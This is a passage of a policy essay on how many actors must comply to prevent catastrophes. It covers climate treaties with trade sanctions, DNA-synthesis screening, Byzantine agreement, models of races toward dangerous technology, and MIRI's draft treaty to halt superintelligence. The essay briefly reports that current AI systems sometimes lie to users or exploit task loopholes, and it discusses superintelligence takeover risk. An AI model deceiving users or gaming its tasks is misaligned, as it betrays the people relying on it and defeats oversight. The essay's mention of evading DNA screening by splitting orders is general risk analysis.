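The minimum coalition is smaller when compliance is cheaper or trade is more valuable. If c is at least (n − 1) × g, which is 19 in this example, no coalition is large enough, because complying costs a country at least as much as all its trade is worth.

Everybody joining and nobody joining are both equilibria, so the plan still needs a way to get the first 12 countries to join. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, concluded that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause. In the example, the treaty could take effect only after 13 countries ratify. Countries would then lose nothing by ratifying early, and once the treaty was in force, each of the 13 would have 12 fellow members and would want to stay. If the threat works, every country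 joins and none has to restrict trade.

Without such a clause, countries have to guess what the others will do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, found that when countries decide separately whether to link trade to a public good, at best they face a coordination game and may not reach the good outcome. Large groups in the minimum-effort game failed because of the same difficulty, but with trade linked, a country that joins stands to gain from every other country that joins.

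*How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an Institute of Directors paper by Barrett and his co-authors, credits this kind of feedback for the success of the Montreal Protocol and the MARPOL rules on oil tankers. The Kigali Amendment, which extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, has a similar trade measure that applies only once enough countries have joined.

It is hard to say how much of the protocol's success came from trade, because rich members also paid many of the poorer members' costs through a special fund, and chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries ratified amendments to the protocol faster when they liberalized trade. This fits the theory, although governments that open their markets may be more willing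 to ratify treaties anyway.

### A club with a tariff

CFCs were used in a fairly short list of products, whereas making almost anything emits carbon dioxide. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) therefore proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries without one.

He first considered what happens without a penalty. A country acting alone counts only the damage its emissions do at home, so by his estimate the world's average carbon price would be about 12 per cent of the best level. Voluntary coalitions hardly improve on this. In his simplest model, ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the price would be a fifth of the best level. Larger coalitions fall apart because each new member raises the price all members must pay, which makes leaving more tempting.

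Nordhaus then modelled 15 countries and regions with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. With no tariff, none of them joined at any carbon price he tried.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% is enough to secure all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% is enough to secure all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% is enough to secure nearly all of them |
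| $100 | 72% | Even 10% doesn't bring in every region |

A tariff high enough to get regions to join a club with a modest carbon price can leave a club with an ambitious price with almost no members. When the target price is $100, most regions prefer to pay the tariff, and because few have joined, few charge it. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produces a lower average carbon price than a $50 target.

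Nordhaus illustrates the incentives with the American decision, assuming that the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a tariff of 4 per cent, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Nordhaus attributes $36.7 billion of the benefit of joining to taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, and this amount would shrink as they joined. But even without it, joining would beat staying out by $7.4 billion.

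These results depend heavily on his assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. A large importer that charges a small tariff can force foreign sellers to lower their prices, so in the model, with a 2 per cent tariff, the United States would gain $23 billion a year even if it were the club's only member. Real trading partners would probably respond with tariffs. Altiorem summarizes research finding that retaliation could cancel out a large coalition's environmental gains and that coalitions were unlikely to last without the United States and Europe. If early members lose money, the club again has to reach some minimum size before it can grow by itself.

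Nordhaus's tariff would also conflict with existing trade law, so he wants governments to amend the law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. Amending it would require wide agreement before the club could begin, which is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to work without such agreement.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to change behaviour may lack credibility and legitimacy. When the threat is credible, restrictions can work without being imposed. After the United States put illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods such as Florida oranges, and President Bush backed down before they took effect. But the World Trade Organization had authorized that response, and both sides valued their membership. For climate, Barrett recommends separate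 agreements for different gases and industries, each with enforcement suited to it.

A less confrontational option is to tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, as the European Union began to do for goods such as steel and cement in 2026. This protects members' industries from foreign competitors that pay no carbon price. Nordhaus expects it to do little to attract members, because most emissions come from producing things that are not exported. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so other countries' taxes on that electricity would give it almost no reason to close its coal plants.

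### Controlling what a defector needs

A penalty won't deter someone who doesn't care about it, but a plan can still stop them if they need something that only a few suppliers can provide. Such a supplier or input is called a chokepoint, and controlling it requires agreement among a few sellers instead of many users. Controls on advanced AI chips rely on this, as does Bostrom's proposal to have a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA for everybody.

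Biologists already order much of their DNA from companies that build it to their specification. The Alberta team that assembled horsepox bought its fragments this way. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, has estimated that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

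In an additive problem, it would be excellent if suppliers with 80 per cent of capacity took part. Here it is much less reassuring, because an attacker can choose his supplier. If he picks one at random, in proportion to capacity, he has an 80 per cent chance of being screened. If he knows which companies don't screen, he can avoid screening entirely. The companies that screen still stop careless or ignorant attackers, who may be the most common kind.

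Governments have been slow to require screening, and in most of the world a company can still sell synthetic DNA in 2026 without screening its orders. American guidance from 2023 and British guidance from 2024 are voluntary. In 2024, the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory, but the proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and member governments.

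Companies that do screen can miss dangerous orders. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported that they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 sent them. A buyer can also split a sequence among several companies so that none sees enough of it to be suspicious.

Sharing information would help a great deal. Suppose every company screens its orders and independently catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones. An attacker who tries ten companies one after another has a 40 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the first company to catch him warns all the others, he can't keep trying, and his chance falls to 5 per cent.

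Benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory print its own DNA, could remove the chokepoint by increasing the number of actors who must behave well from dozens of companies to thousands of laboratories. Manufacturers could build screening into the machines and refuse to sell the chemicals the machines need to anyone who disables it. The chokepoint would then move to the manufacturers, but it would last only until somebody made an unrestricted machine or a compatible supply of chemicals. Strict controls can speed this up, because customers whom the existing suppliers refuse will pay well for an alternative.

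### Reaching agreement among traitors

Computer scientists know exactly how many unreliable members a group can tolerate in one kind of problem. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat. Some are traitors and may tell different people different things. If messages are unsigned, so that a traitor can lie about what others told him, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

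The smallest case has four generals, one of them a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has heard. Suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders lieutenants A and B to attack but C to retreat.

| Lieutenant | Order from the commander | What the other two report | Decision |
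|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attack | Attack, retreat | Attack |
| B | Attack | Attack, retreat | Attack |
| C | Retreat | Attack, attack | Attack |

A traitorous commander fails to split A, B and C. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but C is a traitor who claims to have heard "retreat", A and B each have two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so they obey the order.

With only three generals, one traitor can prevent agreement. If A hears "attack" from the commander, and B says the commander told him to retreat, A can't tell whether the commander or B is lying. Unforgeable signatures solve the problem, because A can ask to see the signed order B received. The loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are.

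The theorem guarantees only that the loyal members reach the same decision, so the two-thirds figure isn't a general rule for how reliable a system must be. It doesn't limit what a traitor does afterwards. If four laboratories use this method to agree to keep a pathogen sealed, one traitor can't trick the other three into disagreeing, but it can still open its own freezer. The theorem is useful when inspectors must act together and one of them may be corrupt, for example when they are deciding whether a member has cheated.

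A plan can survive a defector with access to a stored pathogen only if no one can open the freezer alone. American missile officers work in pairs, with launch switches too far apart for one person to turn both. Suppose 100 laboratories each have one keyholder, who has a 1 per cent chance of releasing the pathogen. The chance of at least one release is 63 per cent. If every freezer needs two keys, held by people who decide independently, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

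A second key adds much less protection if the two keyholders share a grievance or if one director can give orders to both. The lock also does nothing about a laboratory that refuses to install one.

### Forcing the rest

Some holdouts don't need the members' trade or supplies and won't accept locks. A coalition or a single state may be strong enough to compel them, in which case the plan needs only the consent of the strong.

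Forcing defectors to comply has worked before. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, its navy spent decades seizing other countries' slave ships. In 1850 it entered Brazilian ports to do so, and within a few years the trade to Brazil had almost ended. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that about 5,000 British people died in the campaign and that it cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for 60 years. Britain could also act slowly, because stopping each ship did some good, whatever happened to the rest.

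Coercion can also drive a danger out of sight. In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that it feared would produce material for a bomb. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to this, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret programme. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over forbidden weapons that the country no longer had, and well over 100,000 people died in the war that followed.

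Whether force is worth the risk depends on how likely it is to work and what else it might cause. Suppose a holdout has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and coercion has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. Coercion then cuts the risk by 5 percentage points. If it also brings a 20 per cent chance of a war a quarter as bad as the catastrophe, the expected harm equals the benefit. A war with a nuclear-armed holdout might be as bad as the catastrophe, in which case even a 5 per cent chance of war would cancel the benefit.

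A power that can shut down any dangerous laboratory can also shut down a commercial rival's laboratory by calling it dangerous. Strong states also tend to exempt themselves. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons can veto any Security Council resolution against them. The plan's safety depends on whoever controls the enforcer, and if a reckless faction captures it, nobody else is strong enough to stop it. Requiring several governments to approve each use of force would reduce this danger, but any one of them could then block enforcement.

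The United States had a chance to try dominance after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. In 1946, it proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to rely on that promise, and the United States chose not to force it to accept the plan. The American monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949.

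## If someone will defect anyway, does complying still help?

When no penalty, chokepoint or navy can stop a defector, everyone else has to decide whether to keep complying, and some people argue that there is no point. In 2014, Hong Kong's riot police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument and notes that people once used it to defend arms sales to South Africa under apartheid.

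The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). One of his examples is a scientist who considers a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but knows that someone else will take the job if he refuses. His reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

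1. If I don't do it, someone else will.
2. The result will be the same whoever does it.
3. So my restraint achieves nothing.

The first premise has to be certain or nearly certain. The second is true only if one actor is enough to cause the whole harm, the other actor is as capable and quick as I am, a delay is worth nothing, and my choice doesn't influence anybody else. If any of these conditions fails, restraint may achieve something.

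### How often are the premises true?

Take a weakest-link problem, where one defector is enough. Let p be the chance that an actor causes the catastrophe if it doesn't comply, and q the chance that somebody else causes it. If these chances are independent, the actor's compliance lowers the total risk by:

p × (1 − q)

Complying does nothing to lower the risk only if someone else is certain to defect, and people who say that someone else will do it often mean only that someone else probably will. Suppose each of 100 actors has a 5 per cent chance of defecting. The futility argument is nearly right for the first actor to comply, because the chance that at least one of the others defects is over 99 per cent. But if that chance were 50 per cent, the same compliance would lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points, which is a great deal if billions of lives are at stake.

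Christensen points out that a seller needs evidence for this prediction before the sale. In one of his cases, the evidence suggests that no other supplier is offering the same weapons in the same quantities or at the same price. The seller makes the sale anyway and later learns that others were offering them. The sale turned out to make no difference, but it was still wrong given what the seller knew.

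In an additive problem, complying still helps even if everyone else defects. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the villagers' 100 bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although all the bowls are now empty. Under Glover's "principle of divisibility", each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. The same reasoning applies to each country's emissions.

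Thresholds are a harder case, because most single defections make no difference to whether the threshold is reached. Kagan (2011) argues that people who don't know whether their own act will be the one that crosses the threshold still have a reason to care about it, because it might be. Suppose a catastrophe happens if at least 20 of 100 laboratories defect, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of defecting. One laboratory's choice decides the outcome if exactly 19 of the other 99 defect, which happens about 10 per cent of the time. That is a good reason to comply, but it disappears if the laboratory knows that 30 others have already defected.

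A substitute may also do the job less well or finish it later. Another scientist might take longer to develop the weapon, and a delay is valuable if a defence is being developed. In the arms trade, an extra seller can lower prices, so a regime that could have bought its weapons elsewhere ends up with more of them.

Glover puts most weight on how a choice affects other people. A scientist who refuses the job on principle may slightly change what his colleagues consider respectable, and he can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. He can also do useful work elsewhere, which the person who replaces him might not have done. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. One person's contribution to a spiral is tiny, but the total effect can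 be large, and nobody knows where a spiral will begin.

Glover doesn't claim that these effects always favour restraint. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and is unlikely to find other work, a fair count of the consequences might favour taking the job. Many people would still refuse, on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer who said that lies might come into the world but not through him. Glover is wary of this principle because refusing to do wrong oneself may leave others to suffer for it. He tests it with Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who can save 19 prisoners from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth, who will die in any case, and he thinks the traveller should shoot.

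But the traveller saves 19 people, while an arms dealer who uses the same excuse usually saves nobody. Christensen cites a variation by the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which the soldiers will kill one villager whatever happens, and the traveller gets some jellybeans if he does it for them. Tadros says it is surely wrong for him to kill, though the villager is no worse off. His example is a strong reply to someone who profits from a harm he could not have prevented, but it doesn't show that refusing makes a catastrophe less likely.

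### When the careful drop out

People often answer the futility argument by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Glover thinks the question is dangerous if it makes people ignore what others will actually do. A state in a nuclear standoff might disarm because it would be best if every state did, and then be destroyed because no other state disarmed.

When careful actors hold back, they can also make things worse for everyone else. In 2003, under pressure from human-rights campaigners, the Canadian company Talisman Energy sold its share of an oil venture in Sudan, whose government was using oil revenue to fight a civil war. An Indian state-owned company bought the share, oil production continued, and the campaigners had much less influence over the new owner.

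Withdrawing from a race can increase the risk of catastrophe if a more reckless competitor stays in. Suppose two laboratories are developing the same powerful technology, and the first to finish ends the race. The careful laboratory's version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the reckless one's has a 30 per cent chance. If the careful laboratory has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first, the total risk is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30, or 15 per cent. If it withdraws, the reckless laboratory is certain to finish first, and the risk doubles to 30 per cent.

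In general, let a be the risk from the careful laboratory's version, b the risk from the reckless one's, and w the careful laboratory's chance of winning. Without a rival, the reckless laboratory may take more care, so let b′ be the risk from its version when it works alone. The careful laboratory's withdrawal raises the total risk if:

b′ > w × a + (1 − w) × b

In the example, withdrawal helps only if it makes the reckless laboratory at least twice as safe. But if the careful laboratory were far behind, with a 10 per cent chance of winning, the total risk with both racing would be 27.5 per cent, so withdrawal would be worthwhile even if it made the reckless laboratory only slightly safer.

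All this assumes that the winner stops the loser from finishing. The table compares this case with one in which both laboratories finish and either version can cause the catastrophe.

| | Both continue | Careful laboratory withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| The first to finish stops the other | 15% | 30% |
| Both finish, and either can cause the catastrophe | 33.5% | 30% |

Creating a deadly pathogen under strict safety rules does not stop a careless laboratory from creating it too, so the careful laboratory has no such reason to continue. The argument for staying in the race is also open to abuse, because each laboratory can consider itself the careful one.

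### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how competition makes teams reckless. In the model, n teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

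Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cost is an extra risk of ε if it wins, which it does 1/n of the time. The gain and the cost balance when s is μ/(en), so:

risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety and the risk is zero. The model has similar but longer formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the results when e is 1.

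| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

The risk is much lower when μ is 10, because capability then helps a team much more than cutting corners does. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

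Knowing more about capabilities also tends to be dangerous. If every team's capability is public, the leading team skimps on safety whenever a rival is close behind. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. For five teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ at 2, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

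A team that withdraws from this race usually makes it safer, and a team left alone has no reason to skimp on safety. This differs from the example of the two laboratories, where withdrawal doubled the risk, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows how dangerous its choices are and cuts corners only to win. The reckless laboratory might be reckless because it doesn't believe in the danger, in which case losing its rival won't make it careful. So before withdrawing, a careful actor needs to know why its rival takes risks.

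### The most reckless player

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes instead that every player's technology comes into use. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its version. If the loosest version passes a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe and gets a payoff of −1. Otherwise the players compete for a prize worth π. Players with looser restrictions are more likely to win, and α measures how decisive that advantage is.

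In its mathematical form, the futility argument is that a player who is more careful than the loosest one makes nobody safer and is less likely to win. The careful player therefore loosens its restrictions to match, and all the players end up equally loose.

A shared level of restriction can last only if nobody wants to go looser. The player with the highest π is always the most tempted, so its preferences alone decide which levels can last. In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to looseness, and N players can sustain a risk no lower than:

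risk = (N − 1)απ / ((N − 1)απ + N(N + π))

Here π is how much the most reckless player values the prize, as a fraction of what they would lose in a catastrophe. With two players, α at 3 and π at 0.1, the risk is 6.7 per cent. If one of them values the prize at 0.4 instead, the risk rises to 20 per cent, and the other can't lower it by caring less about winning. If α is 30, so that a small advantage nearly always wins, the risk is 42 per cent even when both players value the prize at only 0.1.

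Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn finds that two competitors are the worst case if π is no more than 1. With α at 30 and π at 0.1, five players can sustain a risk of 32 per cent, ten points lower than two players can. The results differ because in Armstrong and colleagues' race to be first, a team's low standards matter only if it wins, so a team with many rivals has less to lose by lowering them. In Polborn's model, the loosest technology can destroy everyone whether or not its owner wins, and having more rivals only makes a small advantage less useful.

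If three of the five players withdrew, the remaining two would be more reckless than before, but if four withdrew, the last would have no rival and so no reason to take any risk. Who leaves also matters, because the others can settle on a lower level of risk if the most reckless player withdraws.

Neither model has been tested against a real race. Both assume that the players agree about the danger, choose at the same time and can't make binding agreements, and relaxing these assumptions could change the answer. Polborn also assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If it did cost something, players with much less to gain might stay safer than the rest, but they still wouldn't reduce the risk from the player with the loosest restrictions.

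### Castle Bravissimo

Bostrom's "Castle Bravissimo", an imaginary version of the Manhattan Project, is a hard case for both arguments. Careful calculations show a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere and oceans and kill everything on Earth, and settling the question would take another ten years of study. The project's leaders would want all of humanity to wait, but they would fear that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk. They might test their bomb to keep Nazi Germany from having the only one.

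Whether the atmosphere can burn is a fact about physics, so a second test adds no risk if the first one is harmless. If Germany were certain to test a bomb within the ten years, American restraint would only postpone the danger and would give Hitler a monopoly in the meantime. Suppose instead that Germany has a chance g of building and testing a bomb, and that a Nazi monopoly would be v times as bad as the end of the world. If an American bomb would prevent the monopoly, testing has an expected harm of 0.01, and waiting has an expected harm of 0.01g + 0.99gv. Waiting is better if:

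v < (1 − g) / (99g)

If g is 10 per cent, the Americans should wait unless a Nazi monopoly would be at least an eleventh as bad as the end of the world. If g is 50 per cent, that threshold falls to a ninety-ninth. The futility argument and the fear of a reckless rival therefore both depend heavily on how likely the rival is to succeed.

Germany was in fact nowhere near a bomb. Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Bostrom suggests this worry may have further reduced Hitler's interest. Germany's surrender in May 1945, two months before the first test, ended the threat of a German bomb, but most of the scientists kept working. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of that threat, had already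 left in late 1944, when he learned that there was no German bomb to beat.

Bostrom doesn't think this imaginary disaster is simple bad luck, because the two sides would have waited if they could have coordinated. He says a race to develop superintelligent AI could present the same choice if a leading developer had to either launch an unsafe system or give up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

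### I'll stop if you stop

A conditional commitment is a promise to comply if enough others do. It answers the futility argument, because nobody has to give anything up until there are enough compliers to make a difference. It also answers the worry about reckless rivals, because careful actors don't have to stop unless enough others stop too.

Suppose five laboratories are willing to stop if at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 of the others do, respectively. If each waits for the others to stop first, none of them stops. If they sign binding promises that take effect together, all five stop. Treaties with a minimum participation clause work in much the same way.

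The arrangement can collapse just as completely. If one of the two laboratories that need four others refuses to sign, the other drops out too. That leaves too few for the laboratory that needs three, then for the one that needs two, and then for the last. If the conditions had been 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the laboratory that needs four refused, the other four would still stop.

Looser conditions make the promise more likely to take effect despite a holdout, but they again risk the careful actors stopping while the most reckless one continues. It may be better for the condition to name particular actors than to require a certain number of them. In the race between two laboratories, the careful one could promise to stop only if the reckless one does.

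The careful laboratory would then have to know whether its rival had stopped. If the rival secretly continues with probability d, the total risk is 30 per cent multiplied by d. This is lower than the 15 per cent risk of an open race as long as d is below one half, so even quite poor verification could be good enough. Verification would need to be much better if the careful laboratory also cared about losing the race.

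Polborn's model shows how strong the temptation to cheat can be. With two players, α at 30 and π at 0.1, each expects a payoff of about −0.39 from competing. If both agreed to take no risk and had equal chances of winning the prize, each would expect 0.05, so both should want to sign such an agreement. But a player whose restrictions are 20 per cent looser than its rival's wins more than 99 per cent of the time, so inspectors would have to detect small violations as well as large ones.

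Maximum recklessness by everyone is always one possible equilibrium in the model. Polborn notes that the players can avoid this if they move in turn and each sees what the previous one chose. They would then end up at the safest level that can last without a binding agreement, but in this example that level still carries a 42 per cent risk.

A conditional promise can also be empty. A government that expects its rivals to refuse can offer to stop if they do, and get credit for the offer without changing anything. Even sincere parties may disagree about what should happen first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946 over controls and disarmament. And if every party may resume as soon as another does, a false report of cheating could restart the race.

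A party has reason to make its restraint conditional on others' compliance only when stopping alone would put it at a disadvantage or let someone worse take the lead. A laboratory with a sealed pathogen has no reason to keep it sealed only if its neighbours do the same.

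## How many would have to agree to slow or halt advanced AI?

A company developing advanced AI, unlike a laboratory with a sealed pathogen, expects to gain a lot by going ahead and worries about who would take the lead if it stopped. Estimates of how many would have to agree to a halt range from five people to everyone able to build a dangerous system. The range is wide partly because far fewer actors may have to sign an agreement than have to obey it.

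### If anyone builds it

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes the book's central claim that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. A superintelligence is an AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, preventing this catastrophe is a weakest-link problem, so a ban has to stop everyone able to build a superintelligence.

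Their colleagues at MIRI summarize the reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine a modern AI's behaviour, and nobody knows how to adjust them by hand to give the system a particular goal. Existing systems sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

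According to a review in Lawfare, the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The answers also affect how many actors have to stop. If a careful developer could build a safe superintelligence, only careless developers would need to stop. If people could defeat a hostile superintelligence, a single defector might not cause the catastrophe.

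Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. But the value of a partial halt depends on whether the risk is 10 per cent or close to 100. If five developers each built a superintelligence with an independent 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be 41 per cent. It would fall to 10 per cent if four of them stopped. If each superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, stopping four developers would only delay extinction.

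On the book's website, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* argues that no government that understood the danger would refuse to join, because its own people would die too. People who expect a country to refuse are probably imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think those odds are badly wrong but accept that some leaders may believe them. They want the other powers to warn such a country that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and to use military force as a last resort.

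They point out that even North Korea, which defied international law to get nuclear weapons, hasn't used them. I don't find this very reassuring. A country can build a bomb and never use it, but by their own argument, building a superintelligence is already fatal. A ban would therefore have to prevent building, and sanctions and threats didn't stop North Korea from building its weapons.

### A treaty that starts with two countries

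Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that would put such a ban into practice. It limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a system, because nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it. The treaty is one of several similar proposals; *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

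| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

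Developers have already trained models using more than the limit of 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times that many. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above the limit by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the draft only forbids major changes to them and doesn't require their recall. It also allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

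The limit on clusters helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size would therefore be too slow to be much use to someone breaking the rules.

The treaty could begin with just the United States and China. They would form an executive council that makes decisions by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly every other country. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its legal status is awkward, but it could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

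Countries that don't sign would still have to comply. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They could do the same to a member that cheated. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and the others could still attack it if it later tried to build a superintelligence.

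The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, says that a single reckless project outside the treaty could undo everyone else's caution, but that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker". Both claims can be true if outsiders can't get enough chips to build anything dangerous, because they then comply whether or not they agree.

The team lists several ways countries outside the agreement could still undermine it. Researchers might move to a country that hasn't signed, or a member might hide a project there. Outsiders might find ways to train powerful systems with fewer chips. Their companies could also undercut firms that bear the cost of complying, and those firms would then lobby their own governments to stay out of the agreement. The team proposes helping poorer countries pay for monitoring and letting them use members' computers for approved purposes.

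Cheating by one of the two founders, the United States or China, would be harder to deal with. Members can demand to inspect a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agrees by consensus, so either founder could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues propose that each side keep inspectors at the other's declared facilities and use its own intelligence services to look for hidden ones. But if one side were caught cheating, the other would have to threaten a nuclear-armed power or resume its own work.

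Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, and that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. They think the current race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever first controls a superintelligence might have unrivalled power.

### Who can build it now?

Few organizations can develop the most advanced systems. *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on AI policy, puts the number of frontier developers at three to ten, depending on how one counts. Most are American or Chinese, and those two countries also have most of the hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued, and China 15 per cent. The catalogue covered a minority of the world's total, so these shares are approximate.

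Ownership is concentrated too. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest a combined $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

The supply of chips depends on even fewer companies. In 2025, Nvidia designed the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed to produce these processors. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the specialised memory that AI chips use. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea agreed to stop supplying a buyer, it would have great difficulty getting chips elsewhere. China is the main exception because it is building its own supply chain, which is a good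 reason to include it in the agreement.

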